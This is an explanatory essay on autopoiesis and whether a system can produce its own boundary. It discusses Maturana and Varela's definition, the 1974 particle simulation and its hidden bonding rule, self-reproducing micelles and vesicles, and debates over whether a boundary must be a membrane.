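# Autopoiesis and organizational closure: can a system draw its own boundary?

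## What is autopoiesis, and what was it meant to explain?

Autopoiesis is a theory of what makes a system alive. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed it between 1970 and 1974 and named it from the Greek words for "self" and "production". They described a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing the components it depends on, and in doing so also produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The theory began with single cells. Sociologists and legal theorists later applied it to societies and legal systems, which somewhat surprised Maturana and Varela.

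Anyone can draw a line round some matter and call it a thing, such as the left half of a table or the air within a metre of a candle, but this doesn't change the matter. A bacterium seems different. Its own chemistry makes the membrane that encloses it, and if the chemistry stops for good, the membrane falls apart, regardless of what anyone counts as a thing. Maturana and Varela wanted to say what this difference is, and they thought that doing so would also explain what life is.

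In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana, a neurophysiologist who had made his name studying frog vision, recalls that medical students at the University of Chile kept asking him what living systems had acquired at their origin and never lost since. He had no answer that satisfied him. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but to know when the list was complete, he would already have had to know what a living system was. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, calls such a list the "characteristics answer". He also describes a "components answer", which lists the materials living things are made of. This answer is no better, since a bacterium that died a minute ago contains nearly all the molecules of a live one.

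Varela, a former student of Maturana's, returned from his doctorate at Harvard on 2 September 1970, two days before Salvador Allende's election. In *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, Sáez Rubilar quotes him recalling that the election felt like a second and truer graduation. Maturana was already describing living systems as circular, and Varela remarked that if circularity was enough to characterize them, it should be possible to describe it more formally. The name came from a conversation about Don Quixote, who has to choose between the path of arms (*praxis*, action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, production). The leading journals rejected the long manuscript, and a Santiago press published it as *De máquinas y seres vivos*, with a copyright date of 1972. When Allende's government fell in 1973, Varela lost his post and left Chile. The first account in English,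 *Autopoiesis* (1974), written with Ricardo Uribe, included a computer model of a minimal case. The 1980 volume contains the full essay.

### Organization and structure

Maturana and Varela call living systems machines. They mean that ordinary physical processes, with no vital force, account for everything in a living system, and that an explanation of life should describe the relations between processes without specifying which materials carry them out. They therefore distinguish a system's *organization* from its *structure*. Its organization is the set of relations it must keep to remain the kind of thing it is. Its structure is the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations among them at a given time.

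When the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* gets colder, it builds more unsaturated fatty acids into its membrane, which keeps the membrane fluid. This changes its structure but preserves its organization. Boiling the bacterium until its enzymes unfold and its membrane bursts destroys the organization, and the debris left behind is a different kind of thing. One organization can therefore persist through many structures, and quite different structures could in principle realize it. Maturana admits that the 1972 essay does not fully separate the two terms, and his later introduction distinguishes them more clearly. There he adds that an observer can pick different sets of relations out of one structure and so classify the same object in several ways. This gives the observer a larger role than the word "organization" suggests at first.

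### The definition, phrase by phrase

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as "a network of processes of production (transformation and destruction) of components". The word "network" is important because the components produce one another. Genes specify enzymes, for example, and enzymes copy and read the genes. Destruction belongs in the definition too, because a cell that could not clear away damaged proteins would soon clog.

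The definition then sets two conditions for the components. First, they must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes (relations) that produced them". In *E. coli* growing on glucose, the circuit runs roughly as follows. Proteins in the membrane carry glucose into the cell, where enzymes break it down. Other enzymes assemble the fragments into amino acids, nucleotides and fatty acids. Ribosomes join the amino acids into new enzymes in the order the genes specify. Some of those enzymes turn fatty acids into lipids, which slot into the membrane.

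This production line becomes a loop because the membrane, in turn, keeps the enzymes working. It holds them and their intermediate products together at concentrations where the reactions run fast enough to matter. It also maintains the difference in protons between inside and outside that helps the cell make ATP, the molecule that powers much of its synthesis. Without the membrane, the enzymes would drift apart and stop working, and only they can replace it as it wears out.

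"Continuously" is a strong requirement, because relations of production exist only as processes and vanish when those processes stop. Taken strictly, it has an odd result for the *E. coli* that laboratories store at −80 °C and revive years later. While frozen, they have the structure of a bacterium but are not autopoietic. A defender could answer that the frozen cell is ready to become autopoietic again. That seems right, but it means accepting that being ready to live is different from living.

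The second condition concerns space. The components must "constitute it (the machine) as a concrete unity" by "specifying the topological domain of its realization as such a network". This means the components must determine where the network operates. "Topological" refers to what lies next to or inside what, as opposed to exact size or shape.

Autocatalysis shows why the first condition is not enough on its own. The products of an autocatalytic reaction speed up their own production, so the process is already circular in a sense. But the reaction is confined by a flask that it did not make. Maturana and Varela exclude such processes for this reason. They argue that a system without unity in some space is not distinct from its background, and is one system only in somebody's description.

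Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis does not use the word "membrane". They sort the cell's production relations into three kinds. Relations of *constitution* determine which components are physical neighbours, relations of *specification* determine what the components are, and relations of *order* determine the sequence and speed of reactions. An observer can roughly assign these to proteins, nucleic acids and small metabolites respectively, though in the cell itself they are intermingled everywhere. Constitution happens at the membrane, but also at the active site of an enzyme, where the shape of one molecule brings two others together. They also write that "there is no specification in the cell of what it is not", which bears directly on boundaries. A bacterium has no list of foreign things to keep out, and its boundary results from the production of its own components.

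An autopoietic machine is also homeostatic. It keeps its own organization constant, as a thermostat keeps a temperature constant. Maturana and Varela add that if a machine regulates itself through a loop that runs out into the environment and back, the real machine is the larger one that includes the loop. *E. coli* swims towards sugar, and its swimming alters the concentration it senses, so this rule might seem to make the broth part of the bacterium. To exclude the broth, one has to hold that only the relations in the loop of production define the bacterium, and that swimming is not one of them.

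### What fails the definition

The authors contrast autopoietic systems with a car and a crystal. A car contains linked processes (fuel burns, pistons move, wheels turn), but processes elsewhere produced its pistons and wheels. The authors call a machine *allopoietic* if its product is something other than itself. A car factory is a clearer example than a car because it produces cars but not its own presses and conveyor belts, which somebody has to replace when they wear out.

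A salt crystal is the harder case, because it grows unaided and nobody decides where its faces should be. Maturana and Varela reply that a crystal is defined by the spatial arrangement of its components, the lattice, which can stay fixed forever. A bacterium's spatial arrangement keeps changing as it produces its components, and a snapshot would not show what makes it a bacterium. The salt crystal also takes its sodium and chloride ions ready-made from the solution, so its boundary is not self-produced even though nobody shaped it.

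*Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness* reprints a table by the philosopher Evan Thompson that applies three criteria for autopoiesis. The system must have a semipermeable boundary, a network of reactions inside the boundary must produce the components, and the boundary and network must depend on each other. A bacterium and an amoeba meet all three criteria. A virus has a boundary but no network, since the host cell makes its coat, and an autocatalytic set has a network but no boundary. A mitochondrion, the structure that supplies an animal or plant cell with most of its ATP, has both but fails the third criterion, because they do not sustain each other in the required way.

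### Four consequences

Maturana and Varela draw four consequences from the definition. The first is autonomy, by which they mean that an autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its organization, not that it chooses freely or acts unsupervised. A starving *E. coli*, for example, breaks down many of its own ribosomes and reuses the material, drastically changing its structure to maintain its organization.

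Maturana and Varela use "individuality" to mean that a system maintains its identity through its own activity, whether or not an observer interacts with it. Whether two parked vans count as one delivery fleet or two vehicles depends on the observer, but two touching bacteria remain two as long as each keeps making its own components.

Maturana and Varela write that the operations of autopoietic machines "specify their own boundaries in the processes of self-production". With an allopoietic machine, such as a lorry, an observer has to say what belongs to it by designating its input and output surfaces. A mechanic and a tax inspector may disagree about whether the trailer is part of the lorry, and the way the engine runs doesn't settle the question. For a bacterium, one can ask whether the network makes a given component and whether the network depends on it, and the answer doesn't vary with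 the purposes of whoever asks. But a glucose molecule that has just crossed the membrane is inside the boundary even though no process of the bacterium produced it, so being inside is not quite the same as being a part.

The remaining consequence is that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. This sounds false, since bacteria eat and excrete, but the network is closed only in the sense that its own components produce its components. Maturana and Varela knew that material crosses the boundary. The drawing of a cell at the front of the 1980 book has arrows across it, which the caption explains as the "necessary material openness" of the system. *Cognition from life* gives the thermodynamic reason: a self-maintaining system is far from equilibrium and dies without a continual supply of energy.

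Maturana and Varela reject the idea that something outside the system determines what it does, as a keystroke determines what a calculator displays. Outside events *perturb* the bacterium, and its structure at that moment determines what changes follow. The same dose of lactose sets off a long series of reactions in a bacterium that has the enzymes to digest it, and almost none in a mutant that lacks them. An engineer can still describe the cell by its inputs and outputs. A company that grows insulin-making *E. coli* puts sugar in and takes insulin out, and in that plant the bacterium is an allopoietic component. Maturana and Varela allow for this, and say that it leaves the autopoietic organization intact, although the input-output description does not reveal that organization. They also treat purpose and function as notions that belong to the describer. Luisi (2003), in his review *Autopoiesis*,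 acknowledged that it is difficult to get a complete and clear picture from the primary literature, and the flat denial of inputs and outputs probably added to the difficulty.

### Autopoiesis as a definition of life

Maturana and Varela regard it as obvious that living systems are autopoietic machines. They also make the bolder claim that any autopoietic physical system is alive, so that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life. It follows that people could build a living thing, and Maturana and Varela suspect that those who resist this idea will keep adding requirements whenever a synthetic system meets the old ones. On their view, it also follows that a network either has formed a unity through its own production or has not, and that a system is "nearly autopoietic" only when somebody compares it with an autopoietic one.

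They offer little support for the claim that autopoiesis is sufficient for life. They grant that the only sign of success would be the reader's agreement that all the phenomena of life, including reproduction and evolution, depend on autopoiesis. That agreement would show only that autopoiesis is necessary for these phenomena.

Maturana and Varela deliberately leave reproduction out of the definition of autopoiesis. A unit has to exist before it can reproduce, and evolution requires reproduction with variation, so both presuppose the thing the definition is supposed to capture. They also separate self-reproduction from two processes that resemble it. In replication, a system makes a series of identical things unlike itself, as a cell does with proteins. In copying, some procedure maps an object onto different material. In self-reproduction, a unit produces another like itself through a process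 coupled to its own production, and only autopoietic systems can do that. Before *E. coli* divides, it makes more membrane and enzymes than it needs for upkeep, using the same reactions that maintain it. A bacterium that never divides again is still alive by this standard. Definitions based on Darwinian evolution have more trouble classifying it as alive, because a single cell does not evolve.

The argument from priority shows that reproduction cannot be what makes something a unit, but it does not show that being a self-producing unit is enough to be alive. Critics have disputed that second claim. Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, in *A Universal Definition of Life*, hold that life requires both self-producing individuals and a historical, collective organization of them. Damiano and Luisi, in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, keep self-production but add the system's cognitive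 coupling with its environment to the definition, which they treat as implicit in the original. The question of boundaries does not depend on this dispute, because even if self-production is not enough for life, a system that is not alive might still produce its own boundary.

### The boundary claim

The boundary has remained central to the theory. According to *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, the theory has required from the beginning that an autopoietic system define a boundary between itself and its environment. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) still introduces autopoiesis in terms of a boundary "produced from within".

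The claim that an autopoietic system draws its own boundary has two parts. The first is that the system produces components whose physical relations fix where its network of production takes place. The network could not continue without this boundary, and the boundary lasts only as long as production does. The second is that the system, by operating this way, determines what belongs to it, independently of any observer's choice. Someone who draws the line around a bacterium in the wrong place has missed something about the bacterium, whereas the only mistake they could make about where the left half of a table ends is to measure badly.

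## How does a system produce its own boundary?

It is hard to watch a bacterium produce its boundary, because thousands of reactions run at once and the membrane was already there when the parent cell divided. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Uribe therefore built a computer model with three kinds of particle and three reactions, in which a closed wall forms where there was none before. Chemists later did something similar with soap-like molecules in a flask, and also produced a boundary. Making a system that also produces everything else its boundary depends on has been much harder.

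### Three particles and three rules

The model's world is a flat grid of 15 by 15 squares, and each square is either empty or holds one particle. Dubois and Holmberg (2010), in *Anticipatory Artificial Autopoiesis*, list the particles as substrate (S), which is the raw material, catalyst (K), and link (L), which is the building block of the wall. Particles move at random between neighbouring squares and take part in three reactions:

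- **Composition: K + 2S → K + L.** When two substrate particles lie next to each other and next to a catalyst, they can turn into one link. The catalyst does not change. Two particles have become one, so a square falls empty.
- **Concatenation: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁.** Neighbouring links can bond. A link can hold two bonds at most, so links form chains and never branch.
- **Disintegration: L → 2S.** At every time step each link has a fixed chance of falling apart into substrate. Its bonds go with it.

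Bonded links stay where they are, and a chain of them acts as a filter. According to Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, substrate passes through it easily, free links hardly at all, and the catalyst never. Each of these rules concerns only a particle and its neighbours, with no reference to a cell, an inside or a closed loop.

In *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, Battle follows a single run of the model. At step 1 the catalyst turns a pair of substrate particles into the first link, and by step 3 the first bonds have formed. The chain gets stuck at step 8 because two links that need to join are at too sharp an angle, and the model allows only obtuse angles between bonds. Disintegration, which also wears the wall down, then helps to build it. At step 16 the awkward link disintegrates, the others bond again in a better arrangement, and the chain closes around the catalyst.

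Once the chain has closed, neither the catalyst nor the links it makes can get out. Substrate still drifts in, and the catalyst turns it into new links, which accumulate inside. Eventually a link in the wall disintegrates and leaves a gap. Because there are so many free links inside, one of them will probably drift into the gap, bond to the loose ends and close it (von Kamp, 2002, *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*). If none arrives in time, the catalyst can drift out through the gap. It will then make links elsewhere, and the rest of the wall will decay without being replaced.

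This is the smallest form of the loop in the definition of autopoiesis. The catalyst supplies the wall with links, and the wall keeps the catalyst and the spare links close enough for repairs. Varela calls this "reciprocal causality" between the local rules and the shape of the whole. The shape has an effect of its own, since the same particles with the same rules would repair nothing if spread evenly over the grid.

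### The missing rule

The 1974 paper described its algorithm in detail, but a program that follows the description does not behave as the paper reported. Dubois and Holmberg mention a version written in Pascal that fails even when it starts from a finished cell, with a closed wall and a catalyst in the middle.

The catalyst produces free links inside a small enclosure, where they soon meet and bond to one another. Bonded links cannot move, so when a gap opens in the wall, the links needed to repair it are stuck in short chains a few squares away.

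McMullin (1997) found several significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the published results. With Varela's permission, he published the original documentation and FORTRAN IV source code for the first time, and the code pointed to an interaction that no description of the model had included. McMullin and Varela (1997) call it *chain-based bond inhibition* and report that the autopoietic behaviour depends on it. In effect, a free link cannot bond while it is next to a link that already has two bonds. The intact wall consists entirely of links with two bonds, and the cell's interior is so small that most free links in it are close to the wall, which keeps them from bonding. When a link in the wall disintegrates, its two neighbours in the wall are left with one bond each, and a free link that lands between them can bond to both.

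In the working model, the boundary keeps the repair material in and also keeps it usable. The second function is not part of the definition of autopoiesis and is not apparent from the 1974 paper. A network can make the right components in the right place and still lose its boundary because those components are in the wrong state when the boundary needs repair.

The model's best-known behaviour turned out to depend on a rule that readers did not know about. This does not seem reason enough to distrust the model, because the rule is as local as the others and does not refer to gaps or repairs. But it weakens any suggestion that production and bonding alone are enough for self-repairing boundaries. When McMullin (1997) wrote the replacement program, SCL (for substrate, catalyst and link), he set the old algorithm aside and kept only the general scheme of reactions. SCL therefore shows that the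 scheme can work once the inhibition is in place, but it does not confirm the results of the 1974 program. In response, McMullin and Varela argued that researchers should release complete software models along with summaries of what the models did.

### The six-point test

The 1974 paper also gave a procedure for deciding whether something is an autopoietic unit. In von Kamp's summary, the unit must meet six conditions:

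1. It has an identifiable boundary.
2. It consists of discrete components.
3. It is a mechanistic system, so the properties of its components account for what happens in it.
4. Its boundary exists because the boundary components stay next to one another through their own interactions.
5. Interactions among the unit's components produce the boundary components, either from earlier products or from outside material that enters through the boundary.
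6. Interactions among the unit's components produce all its other components in the same way.

Of the previous section's examples, the autocatalytic reaction in a flask fails the fourth condition and the salt crystal fails the fifth.

The simulated cell does well on the first five conditions but has trouble with the sixth, because no rule in the model produces a catalyst. The programmer puts it on the grid at the start, and it remains unchanged throughout the run. The test makes an exception for an element that the unit did not produce if the production of other components permanently requires it. Von Kamp finds this exception questionable because it contradicts the circular production at the core of the definition, and his objection is persuasive. The model needs the exception to pass its authors' own test, but the exception lets a system pass even when the part that does all the producing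 came from elsewhere.

Von Kamp also objects that the fourth condition does not hold while the wall has a hole in it, because the two loose ends do not interact. A person looking at the screen sees a wall with a piece missing, but only by mentally filling in the piece. Maturana and Varela allow no partial cases, so strictly the simulated cell would have to stop existing at every rupture and start again at every repair. A figure caption in the 1974 paper comes close to this conclusion when it describes production as re-establishing the unity.

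Von Kamp concedes that his demand for an unbroken wall is very conservative. It could be relaxed to require only that the gap usually closes before the catalyst escapes. The boundary would then hold over a period of time rather than at each instant. Applying this weaker requirement would mean specifying how often the gap must close in time and over what period, and the test defines neither.

He also reports a doubt that McMullin raised in 2000. Unlike two touching bacteria, which stay separate, two SCL cells that lie side by side tend to merge, if they do not fall apart first.

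### Later models

Several later models deal with these objections one at a time. Ono and Ikegami's 1999 model, which von Kamp describes, replaces the permanent catalyst with one that makes both wall particles and more of itself from the same raw material. The catalyst and wall particles eventually decay into waste. The particles start out evenly mixed, and repulsion between the different kinds gathers the wall particles into thin films with clusters of catalyst between them. Raw material enters a cell, waste leaves it, and the cell grows until it divides. Someone still has to keep replacing waste with fresh raw material, but a bacterium also depends on food from outside. Of the simulations discussed here, this is the most convincing answer to the sixth condition, because the network makes both its wall and its catalyst.

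Von Kamp's extension of SCL gives the cells flexible walls and lets them grow and divide. It also changes how they maintain themselves so that they can meet his requirement of an unbroken wall. He concludes that his cells are autopoietic and the original SCL cells are not.

Dubois and Holmberg deal with the gaps more directly. In their version, a free link inside the cell can push out and replace an old link in the wall, so the wall can be renewed before it ruptures. They started one run with three catalysts and 90 per cent substrate, and after 500 steps it had produced two closed cells, one of which held two catalysts. However, their rules contain separate codes for the north, east, south and west sides of a wall. The catalyst lays down the first piece of each side, and each piece lets substrate through only towards the inside. The program therefore specifies in advance which side of the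 wall is the inside, which is much of what the system was supposed to produce for itself. The 1974 rules built a less reliable wall but gave a stronger demonstration of a system producing its own boundary.

Other models do not confine molecules to a grid. In *A Hybrid Off/On-Lattice Model of Emergence and Maintenance Autopoiesis* (Wang, Doursat and Bourgine, 2014), free molecules can be anywhere in a continuous space. Battle's particles also move freely, react when they collide, and follow the three original reactions. He tested whether the wall has an effect that can be measured without looking at the wall itself. Starting from 500 substrate particles and counting links once a second for half an hour, he found an average of 12.46 links. When he deleted the bonding rule, so that no wall could form, the average rose to 17.56. The wall slows the flow of substrate to the catalyst, so the catalyst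 makes fewer links. This effect does not depend on anyone describing the chain as a boundary. Battle gives no spread across repeated runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the direction makes sense.

Battle makes a stronger claim from a simpler model, which tracks only the numbers of particles. Without a compartment, the number of links settles at about 16 and depends on the initial amount of substrate. With a compartment, it settles at about 6.6 regardless of that amount, which Battle interprets as the system controlling its own state.

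The equations suggest a less interesting explanation. If substrate enters at the stated rate of 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of links, and each new link uses two substrate particles, then links form at a rate of 0.5/(L + 1). They decay at a rate of 0.01L, so the two rates balance when L(L + 1) = 50, which gives L ≈ 6.6, the value Battle reports. The amount of substrate outside does not appear in this equation because the entry rate does not depend on it, and this produces the stability. A real membrane normally lets more substrate through when the concentration outside rises.

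A more basic weakness of all the models in the SCL family is that they ignore energy. Their catalyst only builds links, and links fall apart without help, so material can cycle forever with nothing driving it. A real catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so it cannot keep such a cycle going. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) present their protocell model as a step beyond the 1974 and 1997 models. They are interested in how simple cells could couple their internal reactions to processes across the membrane, such as the regulation of osmotic imbalances, and they reserve the term "agent" for systems that produce and sustain such mechanisms themselves, by doing work. Laboratory experimenters cannot leave energy out and have to supply compounds that can release it.

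### Micelles that make their own surfactant

The chemical experiments rely on surfactants, such as soap, whose molecules have one end that mixes with water and another that mixes with oil. In water, surfactants can gather into a *micelle*, a tiny ball with the oily ends pointing inwards. In an oily solvent, they can form a *reverse micelle*, which holds a droplet of water. A *vesicle* resembles a cell most closely because it has a double layer of surfactants with water inside and outside. All three boundaries assemble themselves once the molecules are present, so the chemist's problem is to get the structure to produce the molecules.

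Varela and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi argued in 1989 that reverse micelles could come close to minimal autopoiesis. Luisi's group in Zürich then built several systems, which von Kamp describes. Two of them, published in 1991, use the surfactant octanoate, one with ordinary micelles and the other with reverse micelles. The octanoate is made from octanol, an alcohol that does not dissolve in water. Permanganate, which dissolves in water but not in oil, oxidizes the octanol to octanoate. The two reagents can meet only at the surface of a micelle, where oil and water touch. The new octanoate joins that surface, and the micelle grows until it becomes unstable and divides.

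In a third system, enzymes in the water droplets of reverse micelles split an oil-soluble compound at the surface and release surfactant. In all of these experiments, the supply of reagents limits how many micelles can form. The chemists had to provide some micelles at the start, but in 1992 Bachmann, Luisi and Lang demonstrated a system in which micelles form when none are present.

These experiments produce a real loop, because the reaction happens at the micelle's surface and makes more surface. But the loop only adds material. Von Kamp describes no process that breaks the surfactant down, and unlike a bacterium's membrane, a micelle can persist after the reaction has used up its reagents. The experiments show that a boundary can cause its own growth, but not that it needs continual production to last.

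### Vesicles in which production and decay compete

In *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis* (2001), Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi ran two reactions at once with vesicles of oleic acid, a fatty acid found in olive oil. In one, oleic anhydride, an oily compound made of two joined oleic acid units, reacts with water and releases new membrane material. The reaction is much faster once vesicles have taken up the anhydride, so existing membrane helps to make more. In the other, an oxidizing agent containing osmium attacks the double bond in oleic acid and turns it into a compound that no longer forms vesicles.

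The amount of membrane then depends on a simple balance. If *M* is the amount of membrane compound, *v*ₚ the rate of production and *v*_d the rate of decay, then

d*M*/d*t* = *v*ₚ − *v*_d.

Zepik and colleagues could obtain all three possible outcomes by changing the conditions. When production was faster than decay, the amount of membrane grew. When decay was faster, it shrank and the vesicles disappeared. When the rates matched, the amount stayed roughly constant although the molecules kept changing. The 1974 model was meant to illustrate this third outcome, a boundary that persists while its parts are replaced. The word "homeostasis" in the paper's title is generous, because a thermostat corrects a temperature that has drifted, whereas here the experimenters matched the rates through the reagents they supplied.

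Two experiments from 2025 take the membrane's chemistry further. In *Abiotic lipid metabolism enables membrane plasticity in artificial cells*, Fracassi, Devaraj and colleagues used a chemical coupling agent to drive the synthesis of short-lived phospholipids, the class of molecule that makes up most cell membranes. The membrane lasts because synthesis keeps replacing what breaks down. The cycle also favours some lipids over others, so it influences which lipids make up the membrane as well as how many.

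Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025) shone green light on a mixture of simple, nonbiological compounds. The compounds joined into polymers that behave like surfactants, and these polymers assembled into vesicles. As the vesicles grew, they released part of their contents, which formed new vesicles. The light supplied energy, which the 1974 rules had left out.

### What each system makes for itself

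| System | What it makes | What it receives ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 model | Links | Catalyst, substrate |
| Ono and Ikegami's simulation | Catalyst, wall particles | Raw material, solvent |
| Micelles with permanganate | Octanoate | Octanol, permanganate |
| Reverse micelles with enzymes | Surfactant | Enzymes, oil-soluble precursor |
| Oleic acid vesicles | Oleic acid | Oleic anhydride, oxidizing agent |
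| Fracassi and colleagues' membranes | Phospholipids | Lipid precursors, coupling agent |
| Katla and colleagues' vesicles | Surfactant polymers | Simple starting compounds, light |

Some entries in the last column are more damaging than others. *E. coli* does not make its own glucose, and nobody thinks this disqualifies it, because glucose is food, which the cell uses up and has to keep importing. But an enzyme stays and takes part in many reactions, and when it wears out, something has to make another. By this standard, the octanol, permanganate and oleic anhydride count as food, while the enzymes in the reverse micelles are parts that the system needs and cannot make. Each time these micelles divide, the same stock of enzyme is spread across more of them.

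The oleic acid vesicles therefore have a surprisingly strong case for being autopoietic, since they have no enzyme to replace. Their one lasting component is the membrane compound, which breaks down and needs replacing, and the membrane speeds up the reaction that produces this compound. On a generous reading, the vesicles meet both conditions of the definition, with a network that has only one product.

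I don't think—

and the 1974 model helps to show why—that this is enough. In that model the wall has to go all the way round, because the catalyst and the spare links escape through any hole that stays open. In the oleic acid vesicles the reactions that matter take place at the membrane, and the water inside contributes nothing to them. An open sheet of the same material would serve the chemistry about as well. The vesicles produce a surface, and the surface happens to close, but production does not depend on its being closed.

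In the reverse micelles with enzymes, by contrast, the droplets hold something the reaction needs, so enclosure helps the reaction, but the network makes only the container and not the contents. None of these experiments therefore meets the full definition, if that definition requires a network to regenerate its own lasting parts and to need the boundary that holds them together. Ono and Ikegami's simulated cells come closer, but their chemistry is far simpler than that of any real catalyst.

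To satisfy that reading in a flask, a vesicle would have to contain catalysts that use food crossing the membrane to make both the membrane and more of the same catalysts. Making more catalysts is the difficult part. If they are proteins, the vesicle also needs ribosomes to build them. The network would then have to produce the dozens of proteins and several long strands of RNA that make up a ribosome, as *E. coli* does whenever it grows.

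## Must the boundary be a membrane?

The simulated cells and the vesicles all had a physical wall, and the question was whether they made it themselves. But people use the word "boundary" for at least three things, which a textbook drawing of a cell shows as one circle: a *barrier* that slows molecules crossing it, the *region* of space a system occupies, and the limit of the *set of processes* that belong to the system.

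In a real cell, the membrane does not always mark the limit of the processes that maintain the cell. *E. coli* has two membranes with a thin wall between them, so saying where the bacterium ends requires choosing a barrier first. When a virus injects its DNA into the bacterium, the DNA is inside both membranes, but copying it does nothing to maintain the bacterium and usually kills it.

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* provides the opposite case, a part that works outside. It can live on starch, whose molecules are too big to get through its membrane. It makes and releases an enzyme, amylase, that cuts the starch into small sugars. The bacterium takes up some of these and uses them to make more amylase, along with the rest of itself. The amylase is outside both the barrier and the region, yet the network produced it and, on a diet of starch alone, would stop without it.

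An enzyme that a bacterium releases to cut starch in the soil is a harder case than *E. coli* swimming towards sugar. Cutting starch is a relation of production, since it turns the starch into a substance that the network uses, whereas swimming arguably is not. One must either accept that part of a bacterium can float loose in the soil or find a reason to draw the boundary at the membrane.

### What a membrane is good for

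One reason is concentration. If a reaction needs two molecules to meet, its rate per unit of volume is proportional to the product of their concentrations. Suppose the contents of a bacterium spread out into a sphere ten times as wide, which has 1,000 times the volume. Each concentration falls 1,000-fold, so the rate per unit of volume falls a million-fold and the total output falls 1,000-fold. Molecules that break down on their own still do so at the same rate, so a network that was just replacing its losses would soon fall far behind.

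Akbari and Palsson (2022), in *Positively charged mineral surfaces promoted the accumulation of organic intermediates*, argue that the earliest cells would have had trouble concentrating these intermediates because they lacked the membranes and enzymes that evolution later tuned. In their protocell model, mineral surfaces help raise the concentrations. This supports the need for concentration, but the mineral that meets it was not made by any metabolism.

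Molecules can also be concentrated without a barrier. *Entropy-driven amino acid-based coacervates with enzyme-free metabolism and prebiotic robustness* (2026) describes droplets that form when simple amino acid derivatives separate out of water, much as oil does. The droplets have no membrane, but they selectively take up metabolites, and enzyme-free reactions run faster in them, partly because of effects at the droplet's surface. Such a droplet occupies a definite region without a separate wall, but its boundary would be self-produced only if the reactions inside also made the droplet's material.

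A closed membrane can even do harm. In *Viability Conditions for a Compartmentalized Protometabolic System*, Piedrafita, Ruiz Mirazo and colleagues (2012) used experiments and simulations to study a network that makes all its own catalysts inside a fatty acid vesicle. They looked for conditions under which the network could overcome "self-suffocation", where too little gets in through the membrane to keep the network running. So concentration is a reason to hold molecules together somehow, but a membrane does this well only if it also lets in enough of what the network needs.

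The better argument for a membrane is that it gives the unit a location. If the molecules of two identical self-producing networks were thoroughly mixed in a pond, a catalyst from either network would serve both equally well, and nothing would make them two networks rather than one large one. If each had its own membrane, there would be two, and one could point to each. The second condition in Maturana and Varela's definition serves this purpose by requiring the components to constitute a concrete unity in space.

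Gail Fleischaker, a theorist of the origins of life, reads the theory strictly and requires a membrane. In her thesis, she limits the domains in which autopoiesis can occur and argues that the structure and organization of the earliest living system must have originated together. If the membrane is part of that structure, no network was alive before a membrane enclosed it. On this strict reading, once the amylase crosses the membrane, it is a product that has left the system, like waste. But the amylase differs from waste because *B. subtilis* needs it to live on starch.

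### Limits that are not in space

In *The Role of the Spatial Boundary in Autopoiesis*, Virgo, Egbert and Froese think the literature has confused a system's spatial boundary with what they call its *operational limits*. The system produces its spatial boundary, which distinguishes it as a unit in space. Its operational limits determine which processes are part of it. They accept that the spatial boundary is important to many processes in an organism, but deny that it determines which processes belong.

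They tentatively define a process as something that tends to happen whenever the right conditions are met, such as the fermentation of sugar into alcohol. One process depends on another when the second produces a condition that the first requires. Their example is a diagram of eight processes joined by arrows that mean "enables". Four of them, labelled *a*, *b*, *c* and *M*, form a loop, and *M* generates the spatial boundary. The other four (*w*, *x*, *y* and *z*) are outside the operational limits because none of them is part of a loop.

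The diagram doesn't show where these processes take place. Virgo and colleagues point out that the spatial boundary might enclose only *a*, *b* and *z*. Then *c* is part of the system but happens outside the boundary, like the cutting of starch, and *z* happens inside the boundary but isn't part of the system, like the copying of viral DNA. So they say it would be a mistake to draw the membrane as a circle around the diagram. The membrane appears in the diagram only as *M*, one process among others.

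Virgo and colleagues also claim support from Maturana and Varela's rule that a machine with a feedback loop through its environment is really a larger machine. By this rule, a thermostat includes the heater and the air in the room as well as the box on the wall, which regulates nothing without them. They apply the rule to an example from the philosopher Michael Wheeler, an earthworm that holds its tunnels open with a sticky secretion that also helps to digest its food. By the rule, the autopoietic system includes the secretion and its effects, and is much bigger than what anyone would call the worm. They grant that the wording of an old text cannot settle what is useful to science now.

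How far the system reaches depends on what counts as a process. In *Towards an enactive origin of life*, Virgo (2016) complains that Maturana and Varela give no examples, and offers his own: a step in a metabolic pathway, the transport of ions, reacting to a stimulus, learning to walk. This list is broad, since the original definition refers to processes of *production*, and it is not obvious which component learning to walk produces. But movement can contribute directly to production. Virgo also describes an experiment in which Martin Hanczyc and colleagues put oil droplets into water, loaded with the same oleic anhydride that fed the vesicles. The anhydride reacted at the droplet's surface to make surfactant, and the droplet began to move. Currents inside it then carried fresh anhydride to the surface, which kept both the reaction and the movement going. Since the movement helps sustain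 production, there is no good reason to exclude it from the system's processes.

The extended reading can count two separate systems as one, at least as Virgo and colleagues word their test. They require each process in the set to enable some process in the set and to depend on some process in the set. Two bacteria in different ponds pass this test as a single set, because each process enables and depends on processes in its own bacterium. Virgo and colleagues add that the test picks out a "strongly connected" part of the diagram, in which arrows lead from any process to any other. This requirement is stricter than their wording of the test, and it does separate the two bacteria.

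The test doesn't separate bacteria that share a patch of starch. Amylase drifts, so much of the sugar each bacterium takes up comes from enzyme its neighbours released. If each depends on the others' amylase, arrows run from every cell to every other, and the whole patch is one strongly connected set. The diagram has the same problem on a smaller scale, because *M*, *b* and *c* form a closed loop inside the larger one, and the test doesn't determine which loop is the system. Virgo and colleagues recognize that closed loops occur at every scale up to the whole planet, and count as autopoietic only those that produce a spatially bounded structure. This rules out loops with no such structure, but it doesn't single out one system in either example, because both loops in the diagram contain *M* and the patch of bacteria contains thousands of membranes.

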